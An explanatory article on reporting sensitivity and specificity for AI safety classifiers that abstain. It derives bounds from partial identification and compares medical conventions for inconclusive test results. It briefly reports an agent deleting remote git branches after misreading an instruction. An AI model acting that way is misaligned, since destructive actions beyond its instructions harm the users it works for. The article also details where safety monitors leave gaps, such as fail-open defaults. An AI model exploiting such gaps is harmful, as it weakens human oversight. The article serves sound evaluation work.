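# Reporting the sensitivity and specificity of safety classifiers that abstain

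## What a safety classifier decides, and what it leaves undecided

A safety classifier is a program that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs, or planned actions and marks each item "flag" or "pass". Evaluators usually report two rates. Sensitivity, called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of benign items that it passes. Here, a test item is harmful if its correct label is "should be flagged" and benign if its correct label is "should not be flagged".

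Sensitivity and specificity are defined for classifiers that either flag or pass every item. Many safety classifiers sometimes answer "unsure", hand the case to a person, or produce output that no script can read. Any outcome other than "flag" or "pass" is an abstention, whatever the reason. A classifier that abstains has no single sensitivity or specificity until someone specifies how to count the abstentions, and that choice can change the figures substantially.

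### What the classifiers screen

Chat products usually screen both the user's prompt and the language model's reply. Microsoft's filter for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud is typical. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, classifiers check both texts for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each with four severity levels. The service returns an error if the prompt exceeds the permitted level, and an empty or shortened reply if the model's output does.

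Developers who run their own models often use a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts. Their sensitivity ranged from 15.8% to 84.0%, and the largest model, with 20 billion parameters, caught only about a quarter of the unsafe prompts.

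A classifier can also screen the actions of an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a classifier in the company's coding agent. It judges shell commands, web requests and other risky steps before they run, so that the user doesn't have to approve them. It is meant to prevent incidents like one in Anthropic's log, in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches. The company made this screening the default for its Pro, Max and Team subscribers in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

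### The rates and the curve

The same two rates describe medical tests, with "diseased" in place of "harmful". MedCalc's *ROC curve analysis*, a manual page for a medical statistics program, derives them from a two-by-two table. A harmful item that the classifier flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it passes is a false negative (FN), or miss. A benign item that it flags is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and one that it passes is a true negative (TN). Then

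$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}.$$

The false positive rate is one minus the specificity.

Neither rate means much without the other. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested general-purpose language models as moderators on seven safety benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 7.7% of the harmful items but flagged 84.8% of the benign ones. OLMo-2-7B missed 54.1% of the harmful items and flagged 9.8% of the benign ones.

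Precision is the proportion of flagged items that are harmful, TP/(TP + FP). Many guard-model papers lead with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, but F1 does not use true negatives. A classifier can also have high precision and poor sensitivity. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, ShieldGemma had the best precision of the guard models, at 82.2%, but missed more than half of the unsafe prompts.

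Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. MedCalc gives the example of a medical test with a sensitivity of 90.9% and a specificity of 91.1%. In a sample where 55 of 100 people have the disease, 50 of the 54 positive results are correct, a precision of 92.6%. In a population where one person in ten has the disease, the same test's precision falls to 53.2%. Sensitivity and specificity do not change automatically with prevalence, which is a good reason to report them for a classifier whose test set contains far more harmful material than its real traffic will. Prevalence still matters when choosing between classifiers. Hu found that OLMo-2-7B, despite its many misses, had the lowest cost when harmful content made up 5% of traffic or less, because false alarms then account for most of the cost.

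Most classifiers first produce a score, which a cutoff then turns into a verdict. Shieldstral, a safety classifier with 3 billion parameters, receives a question about a piece of content, and the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its answer give a continuous safety score (*Shieldstral*, 2026). If a high score means danger, raising the cutoff makes the classifier flag less, so specificity goes up and sensitivity goes down. In MedCalc's example, moving the cutoff from 108.9 to 114.8 raises specificity from 91.1% to 97.8% and lowers sensitivity from 90.9% to 76.4%.

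The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots that trade-off, with sensitivity on the vertical axis, the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, and one point for each possible cutoff. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Each point on an ordinary ROC curve assumes a single cutoff that divides all items into two groups.

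### Five sources of abstention

Statisticians have long studied classifiers that deliberately decline to answer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) cites work by Chow from 1957 and lists later names for the idea, including "selective prediction" and classification with a "reject option". In that literature, a classifier abstains so that the case can go to a human expert or a stronger model, or so that more data can be collected. Safety classifiers abstain for those reasons too, but they also abstain by accident.

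A classifier can abstain by using two cutoffs instead of one. The system passes items that score below the lower cutoff, flags those above the upper one, and abstains on those in between, a range statisticians call an indeterminacy zone or gray zone. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes this rule in general terms, with manual review for the middle range, and lists content moderation among its uses. A related method ranks items by the model's confidence and sets aside those with the lowest confidence. When Hu set aside half of the items this way, the error rate of Gemma-2-9B fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half.

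Some guard models have a third label, besides safe and unsafe, for doubtful cases, such as Qwen Guard's "controversial". The model's training fixes the boundary, so the operator has no cutoff to adjust. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, which raised Qwen Guard's measured sensitivity by 37 percentage points.

Evaluators often have a general-purpose language model, called an AI judge, grade transcripts. The model has its own safety training and can refuse to grade a transcript because of its content. These refusals probably fall mostly on harmful items, so ignoring them is risky.

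An **unparseable or failed output** provides no usable verdict, for example because the model wrote a long answer where the script expected one word, or because the request timed out. How often this happens varies widely. Hu could not parse 2 of 8,388 outputs, too few to affect the results. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge grade 1.9 million responses on a scale that reserved 0 for invalid or missing entries, which made up 0.7% of the total, or roughly 13,000 responses. They treated these entries as "missing at random", which assumes that, among otherwise similar items, unsafe responses are no more likely than safe ones to lack a verdict. Harsh and colleagues excluded outputs labelled "error" and did not report how many there were.

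**Planned escalation to a reviewer.** A classifier may leave cases open for a reviewer, either a person or a second model, to settle. Anthropic's action classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err toward blocking, gives a one-word answer. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage, which reasons at length and decides whether to block them. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the first stage flagged 8.5% of the benign ones and the whole pipeline blocked 0.4%. The 8.5% is a false positive rate if "the classifier" means the first stage alone, and a referral rate if it means both stages.

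These sources overlap in practice, since a score in the gray zone often triggers an escalation. They are still worth distinguishing because an operator can narrow a gray zone or hire more reviewers, but a judge that refuses to answer or a broken parser needs a different fix.

### The default action

A deployed system must either pass a prompt to the model or block it, even when the classifier abstains, whereas an evaluator can leave that cell blank. The system's default action is what it does with an abstention that nobody reviews. For failed outputs, the default is often to let the item through. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, Microsoft completes the request without filtering and attaches an error object to the response, which the application's developer must check for. Guardrails, OpenAI's library for wrapping checks around model calls, also lets requests through by default. In its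 default "fail-safe" setting, a check that fails to run counts as not triggered, and the request continues. Developers can instead turn on a "fail-secure" mode, in which, according to OpenAI's documentation, the failure raises an exception.

There are reasonable grounds for letting prompts through when the filter is down, since an outage would otherwise take down the whole product. But a harmful prompt that arrives during the outage is then treated the same as one that the classifier examined and passed. An evaluation that discards failed outputs will not show the difference between these two cases.

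Anthropic's agent uses the other kind of default. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system stops and asks the user. If the agent is running inside a script with no user to ask, it terminates the process. A user who is available may still answer wrongly. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic inserted one plainly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier.

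### A table with three columns

The two-by-two table has no cell for outputs that leave a case undecided. For example, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) defines the number of records as TP + FP + TN + FN and counts only "valid" records, so the total excludes invalid outputs.

The remedy is a third column. A real example comes from Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, who audited their own screening system, CASCADE, record by record. It looks for prompt injection, which is text that smuggles instructions into a model's input, and it can allow a request, block it, or refer it to a person. Their records for the version without an AI reviewer give these counts:

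| | Blocked | Allowed | Referred | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious requests | 28 | 182 | 3,269 | 3,479 |
| Benign requests | 23 | 1,343 | 155 | 1,521 |

If a referral counts as a flag, CASCADE has a false positive rate of 11.70% and a sensitivity of 94.8%. If only a block counts, the same run gives 1.51% and 0.8%. CASCADE sent 68.5% of the test requests to a human, a share that would be lower in ordinary traffic, where malicious requests are not the majority. The blocks are poor evidence about the detector, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş traced all 51 of them to quirks of the implementation, such as a block threshold that took effect only among the first 48 requests. CASCADE is an extreme case, but a two-by-two table would not have shown that.

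A gentler, invented example is easier to calculate with. Suppose that a safety classifier faces 200 harmful items and 1,000 benign ones, with these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Abstained | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful items | 150 | 20 | 30 | 200 |
| Benign items | 30 | 920 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Total | 180 | 940 | 80 | 1,200 |

The classifier abstains on only 80 of 1,200 items (6.7%), but it abstains on 15% of the harmful items and 5% of the benign ones. Dropping the abstentions therefore removes harmful items at three times the rate of benign ones.

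Dropping the abstentions gives a sensitivity of 150/170, or 88.2%. This is a decided-only figure, meaning that it covers only the items on which the classifier reached a verdict. The formula in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* gives the same figure if abstentions count as invalid records. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrail models, defines recall over every item whose true label is unsafe, which gives 150/200, or 75%, for the same table. The two definitions are identical for a classifier that always answers, and a reader can't tell from the word "recall" which one an evaluator used.

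The benign row has the same discrepancy on a smaller scale. Specificity is 920/950, or 96.8%, without the abstentions, although the classifier passed only 92% of the benign items. The harmful row is the one that could mislead a safety team. The classifier passed 20 of the 200 harmful items and abstained on another 30, which may or may not get through, depending on the reviewer or the default action. Someone who reads only "88.2% sensitivity" will expect about 24 to get through.

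## How abstentions produce lower and upper bounds

Of the 200 harmful items in the test set, the example classifier blocked 150, passed 20 and left 30 undecided. If a reviewer or a default action blocks all 30 undecided items, only 20 harmful items get through, and the finished system's sensitivity reaches its upper bound of 180/200, or 90%. If all 30 are passed, 50 harmful items get through, and sensitivity falls to its lower bound of 150/200, or 75%.

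### Deriving the bounds

Write $H$ for the number of harmful test items, and $F_H$, $P_H$ and $A_H$ for the numbers that the classifier flags, passes and abstains on, so that $H = F_H + P_H + A_H$. Each abstention eventually becomes a flag or a pass. If $x$ of the harmful abstentions become flags, the final sensitivity is $(F_H + x)/H$. An evaluator who sees only the classifier's output doesn't know $x$, but it cannot be less than 0 or more than $A_H$. Therefore

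$$\frac{F_H}{H} \;\le\; \text{sensitivity} \;\le\; \frac{F_H + A_H}{H}.$$

The same reasoning applies to the $B$ benign items, with passes as the correct outcome:

$$\frac{P_B}{B} \;\le\; \text{specificity} \;\le\; \frac{P_B + A_B}{B}.$$

In the example, specificity lies between 920/1,000 and 970/1,000, or 92% and 97%.

The upper bound minus the lower bound is $A_H/H$ for sensitivity and $A_B/B$ for specificity. These widths are the abstention rates within each class, here 15 percentage points for harmful items and 5 for benign ones, and neither can be determined from the overall abstention rate of 6.7% alone.

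The gap between the lower and upper bounds can be very wide. CASCADE's records give a sensitivity of at least 0.8% and at most 94.8%, because it referred 94.0% of malicious requests to a person.

One of the derivation's two assumptions is that the next stage does not change the classifier's own flags and passes. The fast filter in Anthropic's two-stage screen violates this assumption because the slow stage can overturn its flags, so those flags belong in the abstention column.

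The other assumption is that the labels are correct. A wrong label puts an item in the wrong row of the table, and the band does not account for this error. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives separate bounds on sensitivity and specificity for medical studies whose labels come from an imperfect reference test. In its data, the "apparent" sensitivity, calculated as if the reference test were perfect, overestimated the true sensitivity under different assumptions about the reference test's accuracy.

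### Partial identification

Econometricians have a general theory of such bounds. They call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow its possible values but don't determine a single one. Charles Manski worked out the basic case in the 1980s (*Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, 1988), prompted by a study of homelessness. As Manski recounts in *Inference with Imputed Data* (2022), two researchers had interviewed homeless people in Minneapolis in December 1985 and wanted to know what share had a home six months later, but they could find only some of those people again. Counting everyone they couldn't find as still homeless gives a lower bound on that share, and counting them all as housed gives an upper bound.

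Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, states the result for any event whose occurrence a researcher observes in some cases and not in others:

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{observed})\,P(\text{observed}) \;\le\; P(\text{event}) \;\le\; P(\text{event} \mid \text{observed})\,P(\text{observed}) + P(\text{missing}).$$

For sensitivity, the population is the harmful items, the event is a final flag, and an item is "observed" if the classifier reached a verdict on it. In the example, the product on the left is 150/170 × 170/200, or 75%, and the missing share is 15%.

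These bounds are sharp, which means that nobody can narrow them without further information. Every value of $x$ from 0 to 30 is consistent with the classifier's output, so a narrower interval would exclude a possible value. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves sharpness for outcomes with any number of ordered levels. With $M$ levels, the width of the bounds on the average outcome is $M - 1$ times the missing share. For an AI judge that scores responses from 1 to 5, a missing share of 3% would put the bounds on the average score 0.12 points apart. With two levels, flag and pass, the width equals the missing share.

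A larger test set does not narrow the band. If the example had 2,000 harmful items and the classifier behaved the same way, it would abstain on about 300 of them, and the band would still run from 75% to 90%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which only better data can reduce. For a safety classifier, better data would be a record of what happened to the abstentions. The band's endpoints are also statistically imprecise because they are estimated from 200 items.

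### The rectangle and its corners

Together the two intervals form a rectangle on ROC axes. A specificity of 92% to 97% corresponds to a false positive rate of 3% to 8%, so the example looks like this:

```
Sensitivity
  90% |    oracle ---------- flag-all
      |      |                  |
      |      |                  |
  75% |    pass-all -------- saboteur
      +------+------------------+--------
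             3%                 8%
                    False positive rate
```

Each corner corresponds to one way of settling all 80 abstentions:

| Corner | 30 harmful abstentions | 50 benign abstentions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Oracle | all flagged | all passed | 90% | 97% |
| Flag-all | all flagged | all flagged | 90% | 92% |
| Pass-all | all passed | all passed | 75% | 97% |
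| Saboteur | all passed | all flagged | 75% | 92% |

The names "oracle" and "saboteur" come from *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves with an Indeterminacy Zone* (Parmigiani, 2020), which uses the two scenarios to extend the ROC curve to classifiers with a gray zone. The oracle settles every abstention correctly, and the saboteur settles every one incorrectly. Medical researchers also use the saboteur's rule and call it "intention to diagnose".

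A deployer can choose flag-all or pass-all without knowing which abstentions are harmful. They can also flag a random share of the abstentions, which gives an expected result on the diagonal between those two corners. For example, flagging half at random gives an expected sensitivity of 82.5% and an expected false positive rate of 5.5%.

The oracle and saboteur corners only mark limits. The oracle corner would require a reviewer who never errs, and the saboteur corner would require one who always errs and so would need to know the right answers as well as the oracle does. A real reviewer falls between these corners, and above the diagonal if they flag a larger share of the harmful abstentions than of the benign ones.

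When the abstentions come from two cutoffs on a score, flag-all and pass-all are also two points on the classifier's ordinary ROC curve. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, builds an abstaining classifier from two ordinary ones, a strict one that flags only high scores and a lenient one that flags more. The combined classifier returns their verdict when they agree and abstains when they disagree. Pass-all therefore reproduces the strict classifier, and flag-all reproduces the lenient one. The ROC curve between these two points runs through the rectangle, so any single cutoff inside the gray zone also gives a result within the band.

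Every point in the rectangle is possible, except those that would require a fraction of an item. Manski notes that the joint range of several such quantities always lies within the product of their separate ranges and can be smaller. Here it is the full product because every item is either harmful or benign, so the outcome for the 30 harmful abstentions doesn't logically limit the outcome for the 50 benign ones.

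### Why the decided-only figure lies inside the band

Write $d = F_H/(F_H + P_H)$ for the decided-only sensitivity, 88.2% in the example. It can never leave the band. Because $F_H + P_H$ is at most $H$,

$$d = \frac{F_H}{F_H + P_H} \;\ge\; \frac{F_H}{H},$$

which is the lower bound. For the upper bound, look at the misses instead. By the same argument, the miss rate among decided items, $P_H/(F_H + P_H)$, is at least $P_H/H$. Subtracting both from one gives

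$$d \;\le\; 1 - \frac{P_H}{H} = \frac{F_H + A_H}{H}.$$

Swapping flags for passes proves the same for specificity.

Let $a = A_H/H$ be the abstention rate among harmful items. The lower bound is $d(1-a)$ and the upper bound is $d(1-a) + a$, so the band has width $a$, and $d$ equals the lower bound plus $d$ times that width. A decided-only sensitivity of 88.2% therefore always lies 88.2% of the way up its band, and one of 99% lies almost at the top. Using $d$ as the sensitivity for all harmful items means assuming that the classifier would detect the same fraction of the items it abstained on, which is a more optimistic assumption when $d$ is higher.

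These formulas also give both bounds when a paper reports only $d$ and $a$. In the example, 88.2% × 85% gives the lower bound of 75%, and adding 15 points gives the upper bound of 90%. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a language model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, reports the accuracy on all answerable questions, which is a lower bound, and the share of those questions that the model declined to answer. Their sum is the upper bound.

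The abstention rate must be for the relevant class, though, which for sensitivity is the harmful items. Someone who knew only that the example classifier abstained on 80 of 1,200 items could not rule out that all 80 were harmful. If they were, a decided-only sensitivity of 88.2% would give a lower bound of about 53%.

The proof also assumes that the evaluator drops only the classifier's own abstentions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) computes its metrics only on the questions for which every compared method produced a valid output. All the methods are then scored on the same questions, but one method's failures remove questions from another method's score. Suppose an evaluator compared the example classifier with a rival this way, and the rival produced no valid output on exactly the 20 harmful items that the example classifier missed. The example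 classifier would score 150/150, or 100%, which is above its upper bound of 90%.

The decided-only sensitivity is correct if the harmful abstentions are eventually flagged at the same rate as the harmful items the classifier decided, which in the example means 26.5 of the 30. Statisticians would then say the verdicts are missing at random among the harmful items.

Whether that is plausible depends on why the classifier abstains. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, describe a classification of uninterpretable medical results by Begg and colleagues. Such results can occur at random, depend only on whether the patient has the disease, or depend on the disease and also correlate with the underlying test result. Decided-only sensitivity and specificity remain correct in the first two cases, because each rate uses only one class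 of patients. Server timeouts, whether random or more common on harmful prompts because those are longer, do not distort sensitivity as long as the dropped harmful prompts are as easy to catch as the others. A gray zone falls under the third case by design, because the classifier abstains when its score is close to the cutoff.

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, measured how much dropping abstentions can distort a comparison. They treat an abstention as a missing prediction and ask how well the classifier would have done if forced to answer. In a simulation with two classifiers that abstained near their decision boundaries, the better one would have been 86% accurate on all cases and the worse one 74%. On the decided cases alone, the figures were 86% and 81%. Dropping the abstentions shrank the gap from 12 percentage points to 5 because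 the worse classifier had abstained where it was weakest.

Manski calls the assumption untestable because there is no way to check it from the data. Estimates can depend heavily on it. For example, the US Census Bureau fills in missing incomes by copying them from similar households, which gave a family poverty rate of 14.6% for 2001. Without any assumption about the missing incomes, the same data place the rate anywhere between 11.0% and 31.5%. The bureau's figure has to be inside this interval because the copied incomes are one possible version of the missing ones, but it is near the bottom because of the copying method.

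### Abstaining more never raises the lower bound

Suppose a developer withdraws some of a classifier's verdicts, so that it abstains on those items. Withdrawing a flag from a harmful item reduces $F_H$ by one, so the lower bound on sensitivity falls by $1/H$ and the upper bound doesn't change. Withdrawing a pass from a harmful item leaves $F_H$ unchanged, so the lower bound stays the same and the upper bound rises by $1/H$. The same holds for specificity, with benign items in place of harmful ones and flags and passes exchanged. Each withdrawn verdict therefore widens the band for one of the two measures, and the new band contains the old one.

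The decided-only figure, by contrast, can rise just because a classifier abstains more. If the example classifier abstains on the 20 harmful items it used to miss, it flags 150, passes none and abstains on 50. Its decided-only sensitivity rises from 88.2% to 100%, although it catches no more harmful items, and its band widens from 75–90% to 75–100%. In the extreme case, a classifier that flags one harmful item and abstains on the other 199 also has a decided-only sensitivity of 100%, with a band of 0.5–100%.

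Choe and colleagues produced a milder version of this effect with a real image classifier. They set one copy to abstain when its confidence was below 0.8 and another when its confidence was below 0.5. The copy with the 0.8 threshold answered a share of cases 20 percentage points smaller and scored 0.06 higher on the cases it answered (a perfect score is 1). The two copies would have given identical predictions if forced to answer every case.

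The extra abstentions can still be useful. The 20 missed items were certain to get through before, and now a reviewer might catch them. The upper bound rises from 90% to 100% because of that possibility. The lower bound stays at 75% because the classifier's output doesn't show that a reviewer will catch any of them.

The result concerns withdrawn verdicts. A retrained classifier may well abstain more often and still have a higher lower bound. The improvement then comes from the additional harmful items it flags.

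### F1 needs the other two corners

For sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator can find both bounds by computing the results twice, once with every abstention as a flag and once with every abstention as a pass. It is tempting to do the same for F1. That does not work, as the example shows:

| Corner | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
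| Flag-all | 180 | 80 | 20 | 69.2% | 78.3% |
| Pass-all | 150 | 30 | 50 | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Saboteur | 150 | 80 | 50 | 65.2% | 69.8% |
| Oracle | 180 | 30 | 20 | 85.7% | 87.8% |

The possible F1 values span 18 points, but flag-all and pass-all give values less than one point apart. An evaluator who tried only those two might conclude that the abstentions hardly matter. The decided-only F1, 85.7%, also lies well outside the interval between them.

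The reason is that F1 combines the two classes. It equals

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2\,TP}{TP + FP + H},$$

since true positives and false negatives add up to $H$. This expression increases with true positives and decreases with false positives. Moving from pass-all to flag-all adds 30 true positives, which raises F1, and 50 false positives, which lowers it, and in the example the two effects nearly cancel. The minimum therefore combines the fewest true positives with the most false positives, which is the saboteur corner, and the maximum is at the oracle corner. Precision behaves the same way, for the same reason. Sensitivity and specificity escape the problem because each depends on one class only.

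### Is the saboteur too pessimistic?

No real reviewer gets every case wrong, and Parmigiani calls the oracle and saboteur scenarios "extreme". Worst-case treatment of missing survey answers met a similar objection. According to Manski's 2026 paper, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed it in 1954, and Cochran later played it down because the resulting values were too large to be useful.

The complaint is fair when applied to both lower bounds at once, because it is hard to think of a process that passes every harmful abstention and also flags every benign one. It is much weaker against either lower bound alone. Sensitivity is 75% if unreviewed abstentions go through by default, which is how Azure's filter treats prompts during an outage. Specificity is 92% if they are blocked by default. A safety team worried mainly about missed harm should treat 75% as a realistic outcome unless it knows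 that someone reviews the abstentions.

The bounds also hold whatever the next stage is like, and any tighter claim has to say something about it. Manski calls the general principle the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. Between no assumption and one strong enough to give a single number, there is a lot of room. Parmigiani suggests tightening the bounds with a known share of gray-zone cases that a person would classify correctly. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), which deals with decisions such as lending, where a lender never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, instead limits how far the unseen cases can differ on average from the seen ones. Applied to the 30 harmful abstentions in the example, assumptions of this kind give the following results:

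| Assumption about the harmful abstentions | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|
| None | 75–90% |
| At least 60% become flags | 84–90% |
| Their flag rate is within 20 points of the 88.2% for decided items | 85.2–90% |
| Their flag rate is no higher than 88.2% | 75–88.2% |
| Their flag rate is exactly 88.2% | 88.2% |

Readers can challenge the assumption in any row after the first, but only if the evaluator has stated it. The fourth row's assumption is reasonable when a system falls back on the classifier's best guess, because the classifier probably abstained on the harder cases. The decided-only figure is then an upper bound. The same assumption would be unjustified if an expert reviewer handled the abstentions, because the reviewer may well do better on them than the classifier did on the easy cases.

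Choe and colleagues show that an evaluator can estimate a single forced-answer score instead of a band if the classifier abstains partly at random, with at least a small chance of answering every input. They suggest that auditors could require vendors to build in that chance. Most safety classifiers abstain by fixed rules, and if a classifier always abstains on some kind of input, an evaluator can't be certain from its other answers how it would have done on that kind. Their estimate also concerns the verdict the classifier withheld, which may differ from what a reviewer would decide.

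When a table has room for only one number, Manski recommends the midpoint of the interval, because it minimizes the largest possible error. For the example's sensitivity, the midpoint is 82.5%, which is at most 7.5 points off, apart from sampling error. The decided-only figure of 88.2% could be 13.2 points too high.

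## How medical testing counts inconclusive results

Medical researchers have argued since at least the 1980s over how to count patients whose test comes back neither positive nor negative. Researchers often dropped these patients or put them in a cell of the two-by-two table where they didn't belong. Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987), in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, proposed a six-cell table that counts positive, negative and inconclusive results separately for patients with and without the disease. The earlier table of CASCADE's blocked, allowed and referred requests has the same form.

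According to Stahlmann and colleagues, Simel and colleagues calculated sensitivity and specificity from the decided patients only and recommended also reporting the "test yield", the share of all results that are either positive or negative. Simel and colleagues did not derive bounds. The invented classifier's yield is 93.3%, which, like the overall abstention rate, doesn't show how many of the undecided items were harmful. The six cells give that number, and the band can be calculated from them alone.

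### Unclear results and failed tests

Simel and colleagues distinguished three kinds of inconclusive result. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet minimum standards. An intermediate result makes disease more likely than a negative result would, but less likely than a positive one. An indeterminate result does not change the probability of disease. Later authors used the three terms interchangeably. *Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) makes a simpler distinction. An inconclusive result is valid if the test worked and gave an in-between answer, and invalid if the test failed or nobody recorded a result.

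Repeating a test after a valid inconclusive result should give another inconclusive result, apart from measurement error and changes in the patient, whereas repeating it after an invalid one may well give a conclusive result. Failures have many causes. Banister, Ramsay and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulties with defining diagnostic accuracy study outcomes*, classed 4% to 8% of outputs as indeterminate in a study of four imaging methods for glaucoma with 943 participants. Some images were of poor quality or contained artefacts, the software sometimes produced no classification, and some patients could not do the test.

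The five sources of abstention in safety classifiers fit this scheme fairly well. The last column is a rough expectation for a classifier with little randomness in its output:

| Source of abstention | Medical counterpart | If the classifier runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the gray zone | Valid | Same score, still undecided |
| Third label, such as "controversial" | Valid | Usually the same label |
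| Planned escalation | Valid | Same referral |
| Unparseable or failed output | Invalid | Often a usable verdict |
| Refusal by an AI judge | Invalid, but related to the content | Often another refusal |

When a judge refuses to grade a transcript because of its content, the refusal is information about the transcript, and an evaluator who records it as a technical error loses that information. Shinkins and colleagues describe a similar case in heart ultrasound. Another team found that whether the image was readable was related to the weight of the patient's aortic valve, which depends on calcification, so even a failed test carried information about the patient.

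### Four conventions and one set of heart scans

Researchers who want a single sensitivity and specificity commonly treat inconclusive results in one of four ways. They can exclude them, which gives the decided-only figures. They can count them all as positive, which is equivalent to flag-all, or all as negative, which is equivalent to pass-all. Or they can follow "intention to diagnose", which counts every inconclusive result as an error, as at the saboteur corner. The result is a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive otherwise.

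Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *A 3-by-2 Table with an Intention-to-Diagnose Approach*, measured how much the method of counting inconclusive results matters for coronary CT angiography, a scan that looks for narrowed heart arteries. They searched for prospective studies in which every patient had both the scan and a conventional angiogram, which served as the correct answer. The 120 eligible studies handled unreadable scans in very different ways, and only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to fill in the table's six cells.

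Across those 26 studies, pooled sensitivity was 98.2% when unreadable scans were excluded and 92.7% under intention to diagnose. The miss rate among diseased patients rose about fourfold, from 1.8% to 7.3%. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.99 to 0.93.

Schuetz and colleagues' summary has no pooled specificity, but Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, reanalysed the same 26 studies under all four conventions. Their model differs slightly, hence the small differences in sensitivity:

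| Unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excluded | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted as errors (intention to diagnose) | 91.7% | 76.2% |

These figures are the ends of two ranges, give or take a few tenths of a point from the statistical model. Sensitivity runs from about 92% to 98%, and specificity from about 76% to 89%. The width of each range is the abstention rate in that class, so roughly 6% of diseased patients and 13% of healthy ones must have had unreadable scans.

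Shinkins and colleagues argue that the right convention depends on what doctors will do with the inconclusive patients. Their example is a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. Of 747 results, five were technical failures, which the researchers excluded after finding them unrelated to cancer. Another 111 were valid but inconclusive. Excluding those too would give a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%. But if the scan were to replace the usual first examination of the bladder, doctors would send every inconclusive patient for the more invasive examination, as they would after a positive scan. Counting the inconclusive results as positive gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 83%, and the share of positive patients who have cancer drops from 99% to 58%.

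This is the medical version of asking about the default action. It also shows why sensitivity alone can mislead. Sensitivity changed by one point here, but the test went from nearly perfect to one where about two in five positive results were wrong.

### Typhoid, and a ranking that flips

The largest swings come from a review of rapid typhoid tests by Thriemer, Ley and colleagues (2013), *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Performance*. One test, Typhidot, looks for two kinds of antibody, IgM and IgG. The reviewers counted IgM as positive, with or without IgG, the absence of both as negative, and IgG alone as indeterminate. In a study from the Philippines, 55 of the 173 patients with typhoid and 55 of the 193 without it had indeterminate results, 30% of everyone tested.

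The reviewers calculated the results in three ways. Excluding the indeterminate results gave a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 44%. Counting them as negative gave 56% and 60%. Adding them only to the denominators, so that none counted as correct, gave 56% and 31%. This third method is the same as intention to diagnose. The reviewers did not try counting indeterminate results as positive, but their raw counts give 88% and 31% for that. Across the four methods, sensitivity ranges from 56% to 88% and specificity from 31% to 60%. With ranges this wide, the results show little about Typhidot's accuracy until someone decides what a lone IgG result means.

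The other studies with known counts had far fewer indeterminate results, and Thriemer and colleagues found no significant differences in overall accuracy between the three methods. But overall accuracy can hide differences in specificity. In one small study from Vietnam, three of 19 patients without typhoid had indeterminate results, and specificity was 89% or 74% depending on whether those three counted as negative or as errors. For three of the seven Typhidot studies, the reviewers could not find out how many results were indeterminate. The highest sensitivity (100%) and the highest specificity (99%) in the review's Typhidot data both come from those three studies. That may be chance, but nobody can check without the missing counts.

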